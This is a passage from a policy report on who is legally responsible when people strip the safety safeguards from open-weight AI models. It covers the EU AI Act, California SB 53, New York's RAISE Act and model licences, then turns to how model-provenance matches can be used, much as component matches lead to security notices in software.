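A regulator could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, since computing power is only an indicator. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the computing threshold as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, and says that most fine-tuning won't qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

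*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible when a modification falls below the threshold, and infers that responsibility stays with the original provider. There may be an exception if the modifier releases the model under its own name or trademark. Many stripped models have new names, so this exception could matter a great deal. However, the Act applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they are free, so it might not cover a hobbyist's release.

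The Commission's reasoning also gives some support to holding the developer responsible. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That reason doesn't obviously apply to a small, well-known kind of modification. The Commission also says that having safeguards doesn't exempt a model from the systemic-risk category, so the developer of a very capable open-weight model must keep assessing and reducing its risks.

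Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model would stop official downloads but leave existing copies in use. A repository such as Hugging Face isn't the provider of the models that others upload to it.

A different EU rule deals with missing safeguards more directly. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers anyone who puts a system on the EU market to create such material or without reasonable measures to prevent its creation, and anyone who uses a system to create it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban doesn't depend on how much computing power anyone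 used, so it could apply to a person who offers an image service built on a model with its safeguards removed.

The EU also has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. However, a service that writes fraudulent messages doesn't obviously belong to any high-risk category.

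Two US states regulate the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and requires more of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this total includes operations used for later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an amendment in March 2026 gave it the same thresholds. Penalties under the Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

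The text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a frontier model. Although later fine-tuning counts toward the total, someone who only spends an afternoon removing a model's safeguards does not meet this definition. The definition also leaves out companies that only host or run other people's models.

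Both laws cover catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, so most fraud would fall outside them anyway. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, also published by the New York State Senate, would have made large developers describe how they tested whether somebody could modify a model dangerously. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

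Licences can apply to people whom these laws do not cover. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence and Google's terms for Gemma models before Gemma 4 both cover derivatives and prohibit certain harmful uses, so a person who runs a fraud service on a Llama model breaches the licence. A permissive licence usually allows people to remove the safeguards, and the only breach may be a missing copyright notice. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on 98 open models without safeguards, and at least 25.5% of the models were being used in breach of their licences.

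A licence is also a limited remedy because the developer normally has to enforce it. The victims of the fraud can't sue over Meta's terms. Orrick recommends that developers require licensees to report modifications, accept audits and cover any resulting fines, but a developer that imposes these terms could lose the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, which depend on people being free to modify and share the model. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

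The table summarises whom each set of rules is likely to cover. Some entries are inferences from the definitions, and courts have not yet tested them.

| Rules | Original developer | Person who removes safeguards | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, with some exemptions for open-source models | Rarely, unless a new name makes them the provider | No |
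| EU ban on abusive intimate images | If it offers a system without reasonable protections | If they offer or use such a system | Not merely for hosting a model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only for frontier models | No, unless they use frontier-scale computing power | No |
| Llama 3.2 and older Gemma licences | Can enforce them | Yes, if they break the terms | Yes, if it distributes the model itself |
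| Permissive licences | Can enforce the notice requirements | Only if they omit the notices | Only if it omits the notices |

The person who removed the safeguards is most directly at fault, but is also the person these AI laws are least likely to reach. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that people who modify models can make the rules for original developers ineffective, and they consider placing duties directly on the modifiers. Such duties would be hard to enforce because, based on the 10a Labs figures, they would apply to more than a thousand publishers, most of whom publish only occasionally and many of whom may be anonymous.

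### What a match leads to in software

Software companies deal with component matches every day and seldom treat them as accusations. When a tool finds a component with a known flaw, it usually leads to a security notice. The product's developers check whether they use the affected version and, if so, update it. A false match wastes some of their time, as when BinaryAI wrongly reported that lzbench had inherited a flaw from minizip. A licence claim requires more evidence, because the claimant has to show that somebody copied the code, that the licence set a condition and that the user broke it. Even then, people don't assume that the component's author is responsible for what the finished program does.

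Model developers could adopt the same practice. If researchers found a backdoor in B, a provenance test could identify the derivatives whose owners need a warning. Cisco points out that without knowing a model's lineage, a company can't tell whether a fault began in the model itself, in its parent or during later fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues note that lineage shows only how a fault might have reached a derivative. The owner still has to test the derivative for the fault.

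Notices work less well when somebody removed the safeguards on purpose. A software notice usually comes with a corrected version, which most recipients want to install. The operator of the fraud service would ignore a notice, but one could still help a company that had unknowingly built a product on a stripped model.

A match can also raise questions when nobody has done any harm. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 partly on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cisco cites the case as an example of why companies need clear information about a model's origin. Cisco doesn't suggest that anyone removed safeguards or suffered harm, so the case doesn't support an accusation of misuse.

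The remaining question is disclosure. Cursor's obligations to Moonshot depend on the terms under which it used Kimi. In the EU, its obligations as a provider could depend on whether its own training used more than a third of the computing power that went into Kimi. Customers might want to know about the Kimi connection to check for known weaknesses or follow their own rules on suppliers. Shared weights don't let Moonshot see customers' code, though some customers might worry that they do. Access depends on who hosts the model and receives the prompts, and customers can learn that from Cursor but not from a provenance test.
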